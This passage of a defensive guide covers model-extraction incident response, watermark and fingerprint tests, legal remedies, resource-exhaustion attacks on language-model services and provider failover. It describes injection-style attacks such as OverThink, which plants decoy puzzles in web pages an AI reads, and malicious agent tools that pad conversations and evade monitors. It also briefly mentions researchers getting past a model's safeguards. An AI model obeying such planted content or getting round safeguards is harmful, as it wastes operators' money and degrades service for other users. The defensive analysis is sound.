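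The reporting also does not show which safeguards worked. Account bans, identity checks and hidden reasoning could all have contributed, but nothing in the reporting suggests that altered answers did. The delay may not have left Z.AI far behind. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which it says matches models with two to three trillion parameters despite being much smaller.

Moonshot has reportedly started distilling models from Google and Meta because those from OpenAI and Anthropic had become harder to copy. An owner can therefore benefit from making its model harder to copy than its competitors' models, even if the extractor then copies those instead. The payments company cannot count on this if it has the only good document reader on the market.

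## What to do after a model has been copied

Once a company confirms or strongly suspects that someone has copied its model, it can stop further theft, find out what the thief has and make the copy less useful. It should plan the order of these steps, because blocking accounts or restarting machines too early can destroy evidence.

### The first hours

| Step | Stolen weights | Extraction through the API |
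|---|---|---|
| Preserve evidence | Disconnect the machine from the network but leave it on, so its memory survives. Copy storage and network logs. | Copy query, account and payment logs. Pause automatic deletion. |
| Close the route | Disable the account the thief used. | Block all linked accounts together and tell the holders in writing that their access has ended. |
| Replace keys and credentials | Replace every secret the thief could have read. | Replace any API keys stolen from real customers. |
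| Establish what left | Compare the data sent out with the size of the weights. Look for missing training data, code and instructions. | Count the answers each linked group received, by type of document. |
| Notify | Tell supervisors, police, insurers and customers, as law and contracts require. | Tell resellers and any customers whose keys the extractor used. |
| Decide about the service | Replace the model if a copy would help someone defeat it. | Usually keep the model running. |

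Saving evidence gives the extractor more time. Ten accounts collecting 5,000 answers an hour each would get another 12,500 answers during a 15-minute log copy, about 6% of the 200,000 needed to copy the payments company's document reader. Saving the logs is worth that loss, but a two-hour delay would give the extractor half the answers it needs, so the plan should limit how long saving evidence can take.

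Engineers should create new keys on a computer the intruder never reached, or the intruder may read those too. They should load the new keys before disabling the old ones, so that the serving machines can still restart.

When checking outgoing traffic for signs that the weights were stolen, the company should allow for compression. The document reader's file is 8 GB, but a thief could shrink it to 2 GB, so 3 GB of unexplained traffic is enough for a complete copy. If the logs do not go back far enough to check, the company should assume that the thief has every version the account could read.

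Theft of a model's weights can also be a personal data breach, because models sometimes memorise parts of their training data, and the document reader was trained on invoices and identity documents. An attacker who instead copies the model by sending it their own documents usually gets back only what was in those documents. Data protection law and DORA both set short deadlines for reporting serious incidents, so the plan should list these deadlines next to the regulators' contact details.

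The company should keep the document reader running, because switching it off would hurt customers without affecting the copy. The fraud scorer needs a different decision.

### When a thief can study the model offline

Criminals can test fraudulent payments on any copy of the fraud scorer, but the tests are much more reliable if they have its weights. With the weights, they can calculate exactly how each detail of a payment changes its score. A copy trained on the scorer's outputs is imperfect, so the original may still catch a payment that gets past the copy.

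The company should change the scorer's inputs, for example by adding information about the customer's device, and send some payments to a second model that the thief has never seen. Until these changes are ready, staff can hold more high-value payments for review. Rolling back to last week's scorer or retraining on the same data would not help much, because either scorer would probably make mistakes similar to the copied one's.

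To measure whether the replacement differs enough from the stolen model, the company could use the stolen model to design 1,000 disguised payments that it passes, then run them through the new scorer. If the new scorer passes 600 of them, what the thief learned by practising on the stolen model is still useful. If it passes 30, the thief has lost most of the advantage, at least until someone copies the new model.

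### Testing whether another model is a copy

If the suspected thief publishes its model's weights, the owner can compare them directly with those of its own model, since separate training runs do not produce the same billions of numbers. More often, the owner can only send questions to the suspect model and look for traces of its own model in the answers.

An owner can prepare for copying by adding a **provenance signal**, a hidden statistical mark, to the model's answers. In one common design, the system uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to select a quarter of the vocabulary each time the model generates a token, and slightly favours tokens from that quarter. A surrogate model trained on the answers may pick up the same preference.

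To test a suspect, the owner counts the favoured tokens, *g*, in *T* tokens of its output. A model that never saw the marked answers should choose them about a quarter of the time. If the choices are independent, the owner can calculate

*z* = (*g* − 0.25*T*) / √(0.25 × 0.75 × *T*)

In 10,000 tokens, the owner would expect 2,500 favoured ones. If the owner finds 2,630, *z* is 3.0 and the p-value is about 0.0013. A model with no connection to the marked answers would produce a count at least that high in about one test in 740. The p-value does not make the suspect 99.87% likely to be a copy. An owner who tests 1,000 unrelated models should expect about one such result by chance.

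A **fingerprint** is a secret question with a prearranged answer that the owner trains the model to give. The payments company could make 20 odd-looking test documents and train its document reader to return a set three-digit code for each. If an unrelated model has a one in 1,000 chance of returning each code, the p-value for three or more matches is about one in 900,000. Fingerprints are most useful for detecting stolen weights, because the thief's copy contains them unless retraining has removed them. Someone who extracts the model through queries will probably not copy the codes if they never send the secret documents.

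A **lineage test** needs no advance preparation. It checks whether the suspect model agrees with the owner's model more often than unrelated models do. The p-value is the chance that an unrelated model would agree at least as often, so it depends on choosing suitable models for comparison.

### Provenance and lineage results in the October benchmark

In an October 2026 benchmark, Liu and colleagues tested three provenance signals on surrogates trained with the SeqKD, QEDKS and SODA attacks. For each comparison, they trained one surrogate on marked answers and another on unmarked answers. A working test should give a low p-value only for the surrogate trained on marked answers. The table shows results for two of the signals: Radioactivity, which favours a quarter of the vocabulary as described above, and antidistillation fingerprinting (ADFP), which is a provenance signal despite its name.

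| Attack | Radioactivity, unmarked | Radioactivity, marked | ADFP, unmarked | ADFP, marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 0.355 | 0.324 | 1 | 1 |
| QEDKS | 0.000000026 | 0.000000025 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| SODA | 0.028 | 0.177 | 1 | 1 |

ADFP found nothing. Radioactivity gave the QEDKS surrogate a p-value of about one in 40 million, which would look overwhelming in court, but the surrogate trained on unmarked answers got almost the same value, so the calculation must have rested on a false assumption. The surrogate may have repeated phrases that happened to contain favoured tokens, in which case its choices were not independent. Before relying on a p-value, an owner should run the test on models that never saw the marked answers.

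The third signal, GINSEW, adds a regular wave to the model's token probabilities and looks for that wave in the suspect model. It reports a signal-to-noise ratio instead of a p-value. The ratio rose with marked answers for SeqKD and QEDKS but fell for SODA. All the ratios were around 10⁻²⁰ or smaller, so even the increases are poor evidence of copying.

An extractor can also rewrite the answers before training on them. In a separate SeqKD experiment, Radioactivity's p-value was 0.309 with marked answers, already too high to count as evidence. Paraphrasing raised it to 0.528, and translating the answers into French and back raised it to 0.797. Paraphrasing lowered the surrogate's accuracy by two percentage points, and translation lowered it by more than nine.

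The benchmark's lineage test, DuFFin, gave each model the same 508 multiple-choice questions and measured how often its answers agreed with the victim's. The three copies agreed on 25%, 25% and 47% of the questions, and four models that were not copies agreed on 28%, 36%, 55% and 71%. The copy agreed with the victim more often in only two of the 12 possible pairings of a copy with a non-copy, so the test scored 0.167 on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect separation gets 1.

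The comparison was hard because three of the four other models came from the same developer as the victim and probably behaved similarly in some ways. With only seven models, even a perfect ranking would occur by chance once in 35 tries (p = 0.029). Each surrogate was trained on only 1,000 queries to one victim, so a campaign of millions of queries might leave clearer traces. For now, neither kind of test is reliable enough to support an accusation alone.

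The company could look for mistakes that the suspect model shares with its document reader. A signal based on word choice would not work here, because an invoice has only one correct total. Suppose the company collects 400 fields that its reader gets wrong, and finds that unrelated products give the same wrong answer for 20 of them (5%). If the suspect repeats 48 of the mistakes, the p-value is about three in 100 million, assuming that the mistakes are independent. But blurred scans could mislead both models in the same way, so the company should test several competitors' products on the same fields.

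### False accusations

*False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2024), by Jian Liu, Rui Zhang and colleagues, shows that a dishonest owner can also fabricate evidence that an independently trained model was copied. The owner makes small changes to inputs until its own model gives a chosen wrong answer. These inputs often fool other models in the same way, so the accused model appears to share a secret fingerprint with the owner's. The researchers' false claims succeeded even against Amazon's Rekognition image service.

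Registering the secret inputs before a dispute does not prevent a false accusation of copying, because the accuser can prepare deceptive inputs in advance. A neutral expert should either check how the accuser made the inputs or choose the inputs independently, then try them on several unrelated models. The payments company should expect a court to ask for these checks, and should ask for them itself if a competitor accuses it of copying.

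### Legal claims and their weak points

An owner whose weights are stolen has a fairly clear legal case. Breaking into a computer is a crime in most countries, and weights that the owner kept under tight control can be trade secrets. Linwei Ding's trade secret convictions, for example, still stand.

Extraction is harder to challenge because the owner sold the answers. *License to Distill*, an analysis of US law by the venture fund Variant, argues that an owner's best claims concern how the extractor got access, especially through fake accounts, and that claims about training on the answers are weaker. Variant has an interest in distillation staying legal because it sees the technique as a way to limit the power of the largest AI companies.

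A provider can sue for breach of contract if its terms forbid customers to train competing models, as they often do. A court might refuse to enforce such a ban, either because it restricts competition or because federal copyright law overrides state contract claims about copying. Terms that require accurate account details or forbid resale are less open to these objections, but the provider has to show that breaking them caused the damage. When the social network X sued the data company Bright Data, the court dismissed the contract claim because X's stated losses came from the copying and sale of data rather than from Bright Data's access to its systems. Someone who copied a model using answers bought from a reseller may never have agreed to the provider's terms.

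**Copyright.** The US Copyright Office does not consider purely AI-generated text protected, and Anthropic's terms give customers whatever rights exist in Claude's answers. Weights are probably not protected either, because a training process sets them. If AI developers argue for a narrow view of fair use, the exception that permits some copying, authors suing them over training data can use the same argument against them.

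Using fraudulent accounts to copy a model may count as "improper means" under trade secret law. But the copier sees only the model's answers, and according to Variant, no court has yet held that answers collected in bulk are legally equivalent to the secrets behind them. The law also generally allows someone who obtained a product fairly to study how it works.

**Computer misuse.** The main US anti-hacking law does not cover customers who merely misuse access they were given. It may cover those who return through fake accounts after the owner has revoked their access, which is a good reason to send written notice with every block. A civil claim also needs at least $5,000 in losses. Courts disagree about whether the cost of an investigation counts, so staff should record their hours from the start.

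Winning a lawsuit may not bring in any money. Variant expects US companies to have strong claims against the Chinese developers accused of using fake accounts, but little chance of enforcing a judgment in China. The payments company would probably sue under European law, which differs in the details. It can still prepare by requiring accurate registration details and making resellers pass its terms on to their customers.

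The benchmark results make the logs even more important. The model's owner could support several of these claims with records linking 40 false registrations to one competitor, without proving what the competitor's model learned.

### US government action as of December 2026

In NSTM-4, a memorandum of April 2026, the White House promised to share information about distillation campaigns, help companies coordinate, develop best practices and explore ways to hold the perpetrators accountable. The memo set no penalties and gave model owners no new right to sue. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, called the promised steps reasonable but too weak to stop Chinese developers, and criticised the memo for leaving out tighter chip export controls.

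In July, a White House official accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable to build its Kimi K3 model (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*).

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) would have the Secretary of State assess which foreign entities are extracting the abilities of American closed-source models, according to *Endorsements* (2026) by FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports the bill. The government would publish a list of attackers and could impose export restrictions and financial sanctions on them.

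The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0 on 22 April. In June, its sponsor, Bill Huizenga, submitted an amendment to the House Rules Committee (2026) that would have added the bill to the annual defence bill. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists amendments for debate by the full House, but the only one under Huizenga's name is about something else. The bill had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass it.

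Maldonado, in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the bill but objects that its definition of extraction relies on companies' terms of service, which vary and often forbid harmless conduct. She also warns that the public list would probably depend on AI companies' reports, which no one would independently check. The weak results for provenance and lineage tests make this lack of checking a serious problem. She wants the government to publish a summary of the evidence against each organisation it lists.

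A newer proposal, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have NIST write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing between developers, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026). The payments company might find those standards useful, but H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would not protect its document reader because the bill covers only American-owned models.

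### Protecting the document reader's revenue

With so little legal protection, the payments company has to work out how much money the copy could cost it. Only some of the document reader's revenue depends on competitors not having an equally good product. Suppose the reader earns $500,000 a month:

- $150,000 comes from customers who also use the company's payment services and would find it troublesome to switch.
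- $50,000 comes from reading identity documents, which the logs show the extractor never sent.
- $300,000 comes from customers who buy only invoice reading and could easily move to a cheaper copy.

The company expects the copy to take 10% of that $300,000 in the first month and another ten percentage points each month, up to 60% in month six, where it stays. A better version of the reader is due at the start of month ten. For an extra $150,000, the company could release it at the start of month five. During the five months in between, it would otherwise lose

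150,000 + 4 × 180,000 = 870,000 dollars

If the new version prevents half of that loss, releasing it early saves $435,000, or $285,000 after the extra cost. Early release saves more than it costs if it prevents more than about 17% of the loss.

Suppose a lawsuit would cost $600,000 and could bring in $1.5 million after two years. The company would need a 40% chance of winning and collecting to break even, and a 59% chance to match the expected gain from early release. At those odds, a competitor in the same country that registered 40 false accounts might be worth suing, but an unknown buyer behind a foreign reseller would not be. A quick court order against selling the copy could justify suing at lower odds, since it might save up to $180,000 a month.

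The estimate depends most on how much better the new version is. Customers may not pay more for an improvement from 97% to 98% of fields read correctly, but they might stay for a version that reads handwritten invoices or has a guaranteed response time. The extractor can also try to copy the new version, as MiniMax did with Claude. The company should therefore offer it first to customers whose identity it has checked, and open it to new accounts only after monitoring has recorded how those customers normally use it.

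## Keeping a model service running under costly or excessive requests

An overload leaves the model intact but, unlike theft, stops customers from getting answers. The number of requests is a poor measure of load because one request to a language model can take thousands of times as much computing as another.

### What makes a request expensive

The servers process every input token, then generate the answer one token at a time, which usually costs more per token. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025, since updated) lists GPT-5.5 Pro's price as $60 per million input tokens and $270 per million output tokens.

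Hidden reasoning adds to the cost because providers charge for it as output. Three reasoning models in the same paper averaged 21,080 tokens on a Sudoku puzzle but 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. An operator therefore cannot judge the cost of a question from how hard it looks.

Agents can cost more still. An agent is a program in which a model repeatedly calls tools, such as a search engine, and uses each result to choose its next step. The model usually receives the whole conversation again at every call, so the operator pays for early results many times. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give the total input over *N* calls as

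*NP* + *TN*(*N* − 1) / 2

where *P* is the number of tokens in the first input and *T* the number that each tool result adds. If *P* is 1,000 and *T* is 2,000, ten calls process 100,000 tokens and twenty calls process 400,000. Doubling the calls quadruples the work. The bill may grow more slowly, because many providers charge less for input they have recently processed.

### Floods, costly requests and attacks on the bill

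An attacker can degrade a model service by flooding it with ordinary requests, which MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems lists as *Excessive Queries*. A few requests that each need a lot of computing can do similar damage, and MITRE warns in *Resource-Intensive Queries* that these may be harder to detect and block.

Some attackers try to run up the victim's bill, which is known as denial of wallet. MITRE's *Cost Harvesting* describes floods of requests and costly requests as two ways to do this. Autoscaling, which rents more machines as demand rises, can make the attack worse. Because the service stays fast, the attack can go unnoticed until the bill arrives. FINOS's *Denial of Wallet via token-expensive or unthrottled agentic calls*, a threat description for financial firms, also covers badly throttled agents, so a company's own bug can produce the same bill without an attacker.

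People who steal credentials usually want free computing, and the victim's bill is a side effect. MITRE calls this kind of theft resource hijacking. *Towards Secure MLOps* describes the ShadowRay incident of September 2023, in which attackers exploited weak authentication to take over other people's computing resources. To use a rented model, a thief needs only the customer's API key.

OWASP, a community that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, groups all of this under "unbounded consumption". OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* also includes model extraction, because it too depends on sending queries without limit. The risk rose from tenth place to sixth in the 2026 list, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Expert votes make up three-quarters of that ranking and recorded incidents one quarter, so the rise mainly reflects growing concern among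 experts.

### From sponge examples to attacks on agents

*Sponge Examples*, a 2021 conference talk by Shumailov, describes inputs that make a model do as much work as possible. Some exploit the way language models split text into tokens. The 16-letter word "athazagoraphobia" becomes four tokens, but with one typo it becomes seven, and a malicious string of the same length becomes 16. Limiting the number of characters in a request therefore only loosely limits the work it causes. On some language tasks, sponge examples raised energy use up to 30-fold and computing time up to 27-fold.

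One sponge example raised a commercial translation service's response time from about a millisecond to several seconds, according to *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026). The paper extends the attack to spiking neural networks, which compute with brief pulses.

Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, tampered with a model's training so that every input, from any user, slowed the model down. Limits on users do not help against this attack, so the owner has to repair or replace the model.

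OverThink attacks a model through the material it reads. Kumar and colleagues hid unrelated puzzles in documents such as web pages. The model worked on the puzzle in its hidden reasoning and then answered the user's question correctly, so the user had no reason to complain. In one example, a question about landings on Mars took 384 tokens with the original page and 10,624 with the altered one. At GPT-5.5 Pro's output price, the cost would rise from 10 cents to $2.87. Reasoning grew 46-fold on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and up to 12-fold on puzzles about longer stories. Most of the defences the researchers tried failed or made the model worse at its task. Blocking the accounts that send the costly requests would punish honest customers.

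Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, attacked agents using malicious tools that prompted a long, needless exchange before returning the real result. The average output of one model, Mistral Large, rose 658-fold, from 87 tokens to 57,255, and the smallest increase in any test was about 66-fold. Most tasks still succeeded, and monitors for suspicious behaviour flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks.

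The attack also slowed other users' work on the same computers to about half its normal speed. While a model works on a conversation, it uses chip memory to store intermediate results for every token. The attack raised peak use of the memory set aside for this from below 1% to between 35% and 74%. The researchers used a simulator with 25 simultaneous queries on one machine, so a large commercial service might slow down less.

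Zhang and colleagues studied attacks on the input side, where an attacker controls a tool the agent already uses and pads its results. Over 243 test sessions, a session's total input reached up to 14,293 times the input of its first call. That figure exaggerates the financial harm because a short first call inflates the ratio. The most expensive attack cost $3.40 and the most expensive ordinary session cost 2.5 cents, a 136-fold difference. This comparison is also rough because it includes only nine ordinary sessions, which had a different task.

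### Why limits should count tokens

Suppose a service can process 100,000 tokens a second. If an ordinary request takes 500 tokens, the service can handle

100,000 / 500 = 200 requests a second

If a service can process 100,000 tokens a second, an account that sends five requests a second at 20,000 tokens each uses all of its capacity. A limit of ten requests a second per account would let these requests through. A limit of 5,000 tokens a second would hold the account to one such request every four seconds, or 5% of the service's capacity.

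A busy service has less spare capacity. At 140 ordinary requests a second, it already uses 70,000 tokens of its capacity, and 1.5 costly requests a second use up the rest. An operator who watches only the request count would see it rise by about 1%.

The sum weights all tokens equally, but the limit can weight them differently. Weighted by GPT-5.5 Pro's prices, an output token would count as 4.5 input tokens. The limit for the payments company's document reader could count pages, because a 1,000-page scan takes roughly as much work as 1,000 one-page invoices.

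### Controls at each step of a request

| Step | Control | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Reject requests without a valid key | Requests made with a stolen key |
| Quota | Limit tokens per account, by minute and by day | An attack spread over many accounts |
| Admission | Reject oversized input and reserve the highest possible cost | Costly requests within the quota |
| Generation | Cap the length of the answer, including reasoning, and the time it may take | Agents that make many capped calls |
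| Each tool call | Check the number of calls, the growth of the conversation and the money spent | Attacks that stay just below every limit |
| Billing | Raise an alarm at unusual spending, then cut off the key | Spending before the cut-off takes effect |

The operator can link accounts the same way it does when looking for extractors, and give each linked group a single quota. Otherwise, 20 accounts at 5,000 tokens a second each could use up the service's capacity without breaking any rule.

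When a request arrives, the system can measure the input but not the answer, so it should reserve enough quota for the input and the longest answer it allows. A request with 1,500 input tokens and a cap of 4,000 output tokens reserves 5,500. If the answer takes 600, the system releases the unused 3,400. Without reservations, ten requests could start on a quota that covers two. Customers who need only short answers should be able to set a lower cap, so that they don't reserve quota they won't use.

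For agents, Zhang and colleagues propose checking total tokens, how fast the input is growing, the number of tool calls, and spending before each new model call. In replays, these checks stopped all 41 recorded attacks at each of three levels of strictness. In live tests, they stopped 23 of 25 attacks, and the provider's limit on request size stopped the other two first.

The growth check caught most of the attacks, usually by the second or third call, and wrongly stopped two of 1,050 ordinary runs. A simple ceiling of 20,000 tokens also caught all six types of attack and stopped no ordinary runs. However, it acted only after about 26% of an attack's cost had been incurred, compared with 5% for a refined version of the growth check. A small company could reasonably begin with the ceiling.

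An organization that runs agents shouldn't assume that its tool software already has such limits. The researchers read the full code of 95 public projects that connect tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. Seventeen had safeguards of this kind, and only one limited cost. The maintainers of the protocol's Python software told the researchers that the application running the agent is responsible for limiting what goes back to the model.

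Separate queues protect important customers when the other limits fail. If a service that can process 100,000 tokens a second reserves 30,000 for customers with contracts, a flood of requests from new accounts can use at most 70,000. The service can let other customers use the reserved capacity when it is idle, provided the service can reclaim it within seconds.

### Stolen keys and spending cut-offs

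Suppose a thief gets the API key for the payments company's support assistant at 6 p.m. on a Friday. The provider allows the account 2 million tokens a minute, at an average price of $10 per million, so the thief can spend $1,200 an hour. By 9 a.m. on Monday the bill is

63 × 1,200 = 75,600 dollars

A daily cap of $600 would limit the loss to $2,400, because the theft spans four calendar days. But the thief could use up each day's allowance in half an hour, and then the assistant would stop too. Zhang and colleagues describe the same trade-off for agents, where a budget stops the cost of an attack from growing but can let the attack interrupt the work.

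The company can avoid much of this problem by giving each program its own key and cap. The assistant's key should work only from the company's servers and expire quickly. The developers' key, which more people handle and is more likely to leak, could have a cap of $50 a day. If a thief gets the developers' key, the assistant keeps running. The company needs to check that its provider enforces limits for each key, because if they apply only to the whole account, the thief can still use up the assistant's allowance.

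An alarm could call the engineer on duty when hourly spending reaches three times the usual level. At ten times, the system could automatically disable the key and switch to a spare. The company should rehearse changing the key, since the assistant's five-hour RTO also applies to this outage.

### How retries prolong an overload

Return to the service that uses 70,000 of its 100,000 tokens a second. An attacker adds five costly requests a second, which raises demand to 170,000. After ten minutes the unfinished work amounts to

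70,000 × 600 = 42 million tokens

When the attack stops, the service has 30,000 tokens a second to spare, so it needs another 23 minutes to catch up.

That assumes customers wait. Most software gives up after a set time, perhaps 30 seconds, and resends the request. If every request times out and the software retries three times, 140 requests a second become 560, which need 280,000 tokens a second. The overload then continues after the attacker has left, and the computers spend much of their time answering requests that have already timed out.

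Retries prolonged a major outage at the cloud provider Amazon Web Services on 19–20 October 2025. According to Amazon's summary, two automated programs interfered with each other and left a database in its Virginia region without a network address for nearly three hours. When the database returned, the system that manages Amazon's rented machines tried to renew its records of the physical servers behind them. The renewals took so long that they timed out, and the system queued further attempts. It recovered only after engineers limited incoming work and restarted some of its computers, about three hours after the database came back. Some customers had trouble starting new machines until 14 hours after the original fault.

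Customers' software can help by waiting longer after each failure and varying the delay at random, so that thousands of programs don't all retry at once. It should also limit the number of retries. If they can add at most 10% to normal traffic, the example service gets 154 requests a second instead of 560. These need 77,000 tokens a second, so the backlog shrinks.

The operator cannot rely on every customer to do this, so the service has to refuse some work, which engineers call load shedding. Suppose it queues at most 2 million tokens of work, which it can process in 20 seconds. Accepted requests then start within 20 seconds, and the service immediately rejects the rest with a message that gives a retry time. It should also drop any request whose sender has disconnected. It should reject free-trial requests and overnight jobs first, and requests from customers with guaranteed response times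 last.

### Planned degradation

Before it refuses customers, a service can give them something cheaper. OWASP recommends designing systems to keep part of their function under heavy load instead of failing completely. The payments company could set these stages for its support assistant, according to how much of its token allowance is in use:

| Allowance in use | What changes |
|---|---|
| 80% | Answers become shorter, and the assistant skips optional searches |
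| 90% | Simple questions go to a smaller model |
| 95% | Common questions get stored replies |
| 100% | Remaining questions wait for staff |

Cutting the average request from 500 tokens to 400 lets the same token allowance cover 25% more requests. Switching to a smaller model saves more, but the company has to test it beforehand. If the smaller model answers fewer than 90% of the test questions correctly, the time the service runs on it counts towards the recovery time objective (RTO).

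Stored replies suit questions that have the same answer for everyone, such as how to reset a password. They must never contain a customer's balance or payment history, and the company should delete each reply when the help article it is based on changes.

Staff can also fall behind. Suppose customers ask 600 questions an hour and stored replies answer 240 of them. Twenty employees who each handle 12 an hour can answer another 240, so the queue grows by 120 an hour. After five hours, 600 people are waiting. Staff should take questions about stolen cards and blocked payments first. If the provider is overloaded, the company may do better to switch to another.

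The stages should end more slowly than they begin. If the assistant returns to long answers as soon as use falls to 79%, use may rise back above 80% a minute later. Waiting until use has stayed below 70% for ten minutes avoids this.

The company's other models have fewer options. The document reader cannot shorten an invoice total, but it can delay processing large archives until night. The fraud scorer does about the same work for every payment, so only a flood of requests could overload it. If that happens, the simple fraud rules can take over.

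### When caps interrupt honest work

A cap can interrupt long legitimate tasks as well as attacks. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, a limit of five consecutive tool-calling rounds interrupted all 60 legitimate tasks, which needed eight to 12 steps. When the limit applied only to conversations that were growing suspiciously, it interrupted none of them, and the four checks together still caught all 41 recorded attacks. A separate spending limit of 10 cents stopped seven of the 60 legitimate tasks.

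In another test, a fixed limit of 10 cents per task let 13 of 24 tasks finish. It stopped nine more after nine of their ten steps, wasting nearly everything spent on them. A second policy released up to 16 cents as the program confirmed that the task was progressing, and 22 tasks finished. Since this policy also allowed more money, a fixed limit of 16 cents might have done just as well.

Agents can also stay under a cap by keeping less of the earlier conversation. Deleting old tool results is risky. When a task depended on them, agents succeeded in only 2 of 12 attempts with each of two providers. When the program replaced the old results with short summaries, agents succeeded in 10 of 12 attempts with one provider and 11 of 12 with the other. On a separate set of tasks, keeping every result in full cost 21% to 30% more than summarising.

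The payments company could let customers give notice of a large job and agree on a higher limit for it. It should also save pages as they are finished. If a cap stops a 900-page file after page 600, the customer can then resume at page 601 instead of paying for the whole file again.

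## Switching models when the usual one is unavailable

On the evening of Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic disabled its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every customer, though neither had a technical fault. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the US Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

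Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and it took effect immediately, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) records the notice on Anthropic's status page at 8:50 p.m. Pivot Point Security put the notice period at roughly 90 minutes, but these times do not support that figure, and Anthropic's statement mentions no advance warning to customers. A continuity plan should assume that customers will get no advance warning.

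Anthropic's other models stayed available. GitHub's Copilot, a coding assistant that offers models from several companies, lost Fable 5 the same day but kept Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 (GitHub, 2026). Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few companies can have depended on it. Companies whose software automatically adopts the newest model were probably the most exposed.

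The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms the next day, but customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer. An outage of more than two weeks far exceeds the five-hour RTO of the payments company's support assistant.

### Outages at several providers

Technical outages are usually shorter but much more common. Pingoru's *Anthropic Outage History* (2026) lists 26 incidents for August, with at least one open for 38 hours in total, or about 5% of the month. Many incidents affect only one model or a fraction of requests. On 16 June, for example, about 10% of requests to Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models failed for just over half an hour, according to Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026).

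Incident records contradict Pivot Point Security's further claim that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini went down at roughly the same time on 20 April 2026. OpenAI (2026) dates ChatGPT's outage from 14:18 to 16:00 UTC and blames an overload of its login system that automatic retries made worse. Claude had trouble only with file uploads, from 13:31 to 14:21, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors for uploading files* (2026), so the two incidents overlapped for about three minutes. eWeek's *ChatGPT Outage Hits Thousands of Users Worldwide, OpenAI Investigates* (2026) reports that most rival services remained stable. The claim of a joint failure probably began with articles such as Moorhouse's *ChatGPT and Claude down for users in global outage* (2026), which relied on user complaints on Downdetector.

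On 3 September, Claude and Grok began failing shortly after 9:25 a.m. Eastern time, and ChatGPT followed at 10:43. Ticong (2026) compared the companies' timelines in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* and found that all three had problems at the same time for 93 minutes.

No company has said that the failures were connected. OpenAI blamed a routing error. SpaceX, which owns Grok's developer, blamed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to "impacted compute partners". ITPro notes that Anthropic rents all the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, so Claude and Grok may have shared a fault. Info-Tech Research Group suggests that customers switching providers, and software automatically resending failed requests, may also have strained the services still running.

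A fault in one cloud region can have similar effects. On 23 July, a supplier's maintenance system removed network routes that OpenAI depended on, cutting off traffic to and from a whole region. OpenAI began moving traffic elsewhere 65 minutes after the trouble started (OpenAI, 2026). Connections recovered about two and a half hours later, but the supplier's automatic protection against floods of traffic then began dropping traffic in other regions. The incident lasted six hours and 42 minutes. OpenAI's customers could not have fixed any of this, and a customer whose own fallback ran in the same region might have lost that too.

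### How shared causes affect the odds

Suppose two providers are each available 99.5% of the time. Each is down for 0.5% of the year, or about 44 hours. If they fail independently, the time when both are down is

0.005 × 0.005 × 525,600 minutes ≈ 13 minutes a year

Now suppose that a fifth of each provider's downtime, or 0.1% of the year, has a cause that takes down both. The remaining 0.4% is still independent, so the shared downtime becomes

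(0.001 + 0.004 × 0.004) × 8,760 hours ≈ 8.9 hours a year

Each provider is as reliable as before, but the customer is without both about 40 times as long. Adding a third provider exposed to the same cause would barely help, because that cause alone makes them all unavailable 0.1% of the time, or 8.8 hours a year. A third provider outside the shared cause would cut the time without any provider to about five minutes a year, even if it worked only 99% of the time. When choosing a fallback, the company should therefore care more about what it shares with the usual model than about its advertised availability.

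Nobody knows what share of outages have a cause common to several providers, and the morning of 3 September is too little evidence to estimate it. If three providers each had an incident open 5% of the time, as Anthropic did in August, and their incidents were independent, all three would have incidents open at once for about 66 minutes a year. The outages of 3 September were more serious than most incidents, which makes coincidence somewhat less likely.

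The company can at least look for shared causes of failure in advance by asking each provider which clouds, data centres and login services it uses. Some dependencies are contractual. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) quotes Elon Musk's condition that SpaceX can take back the computers it leases to Anthropic if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. Government action can also affect more than one provider. Pivot Point Security reports that, two weeks after the Fable 5 order, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to approved partners. Using two American providers may therefore offer little protection against a change in American policy.

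### Comparing the substitutes

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so that anyone can download and run it.

| Substitute | Failures it survives | Failures it may not survive | Cost | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, same provider | Fault or ban limited to the newest model | Provider-wide outage, blocked account | Little beyond normal use | Replace it before the provider retires it |
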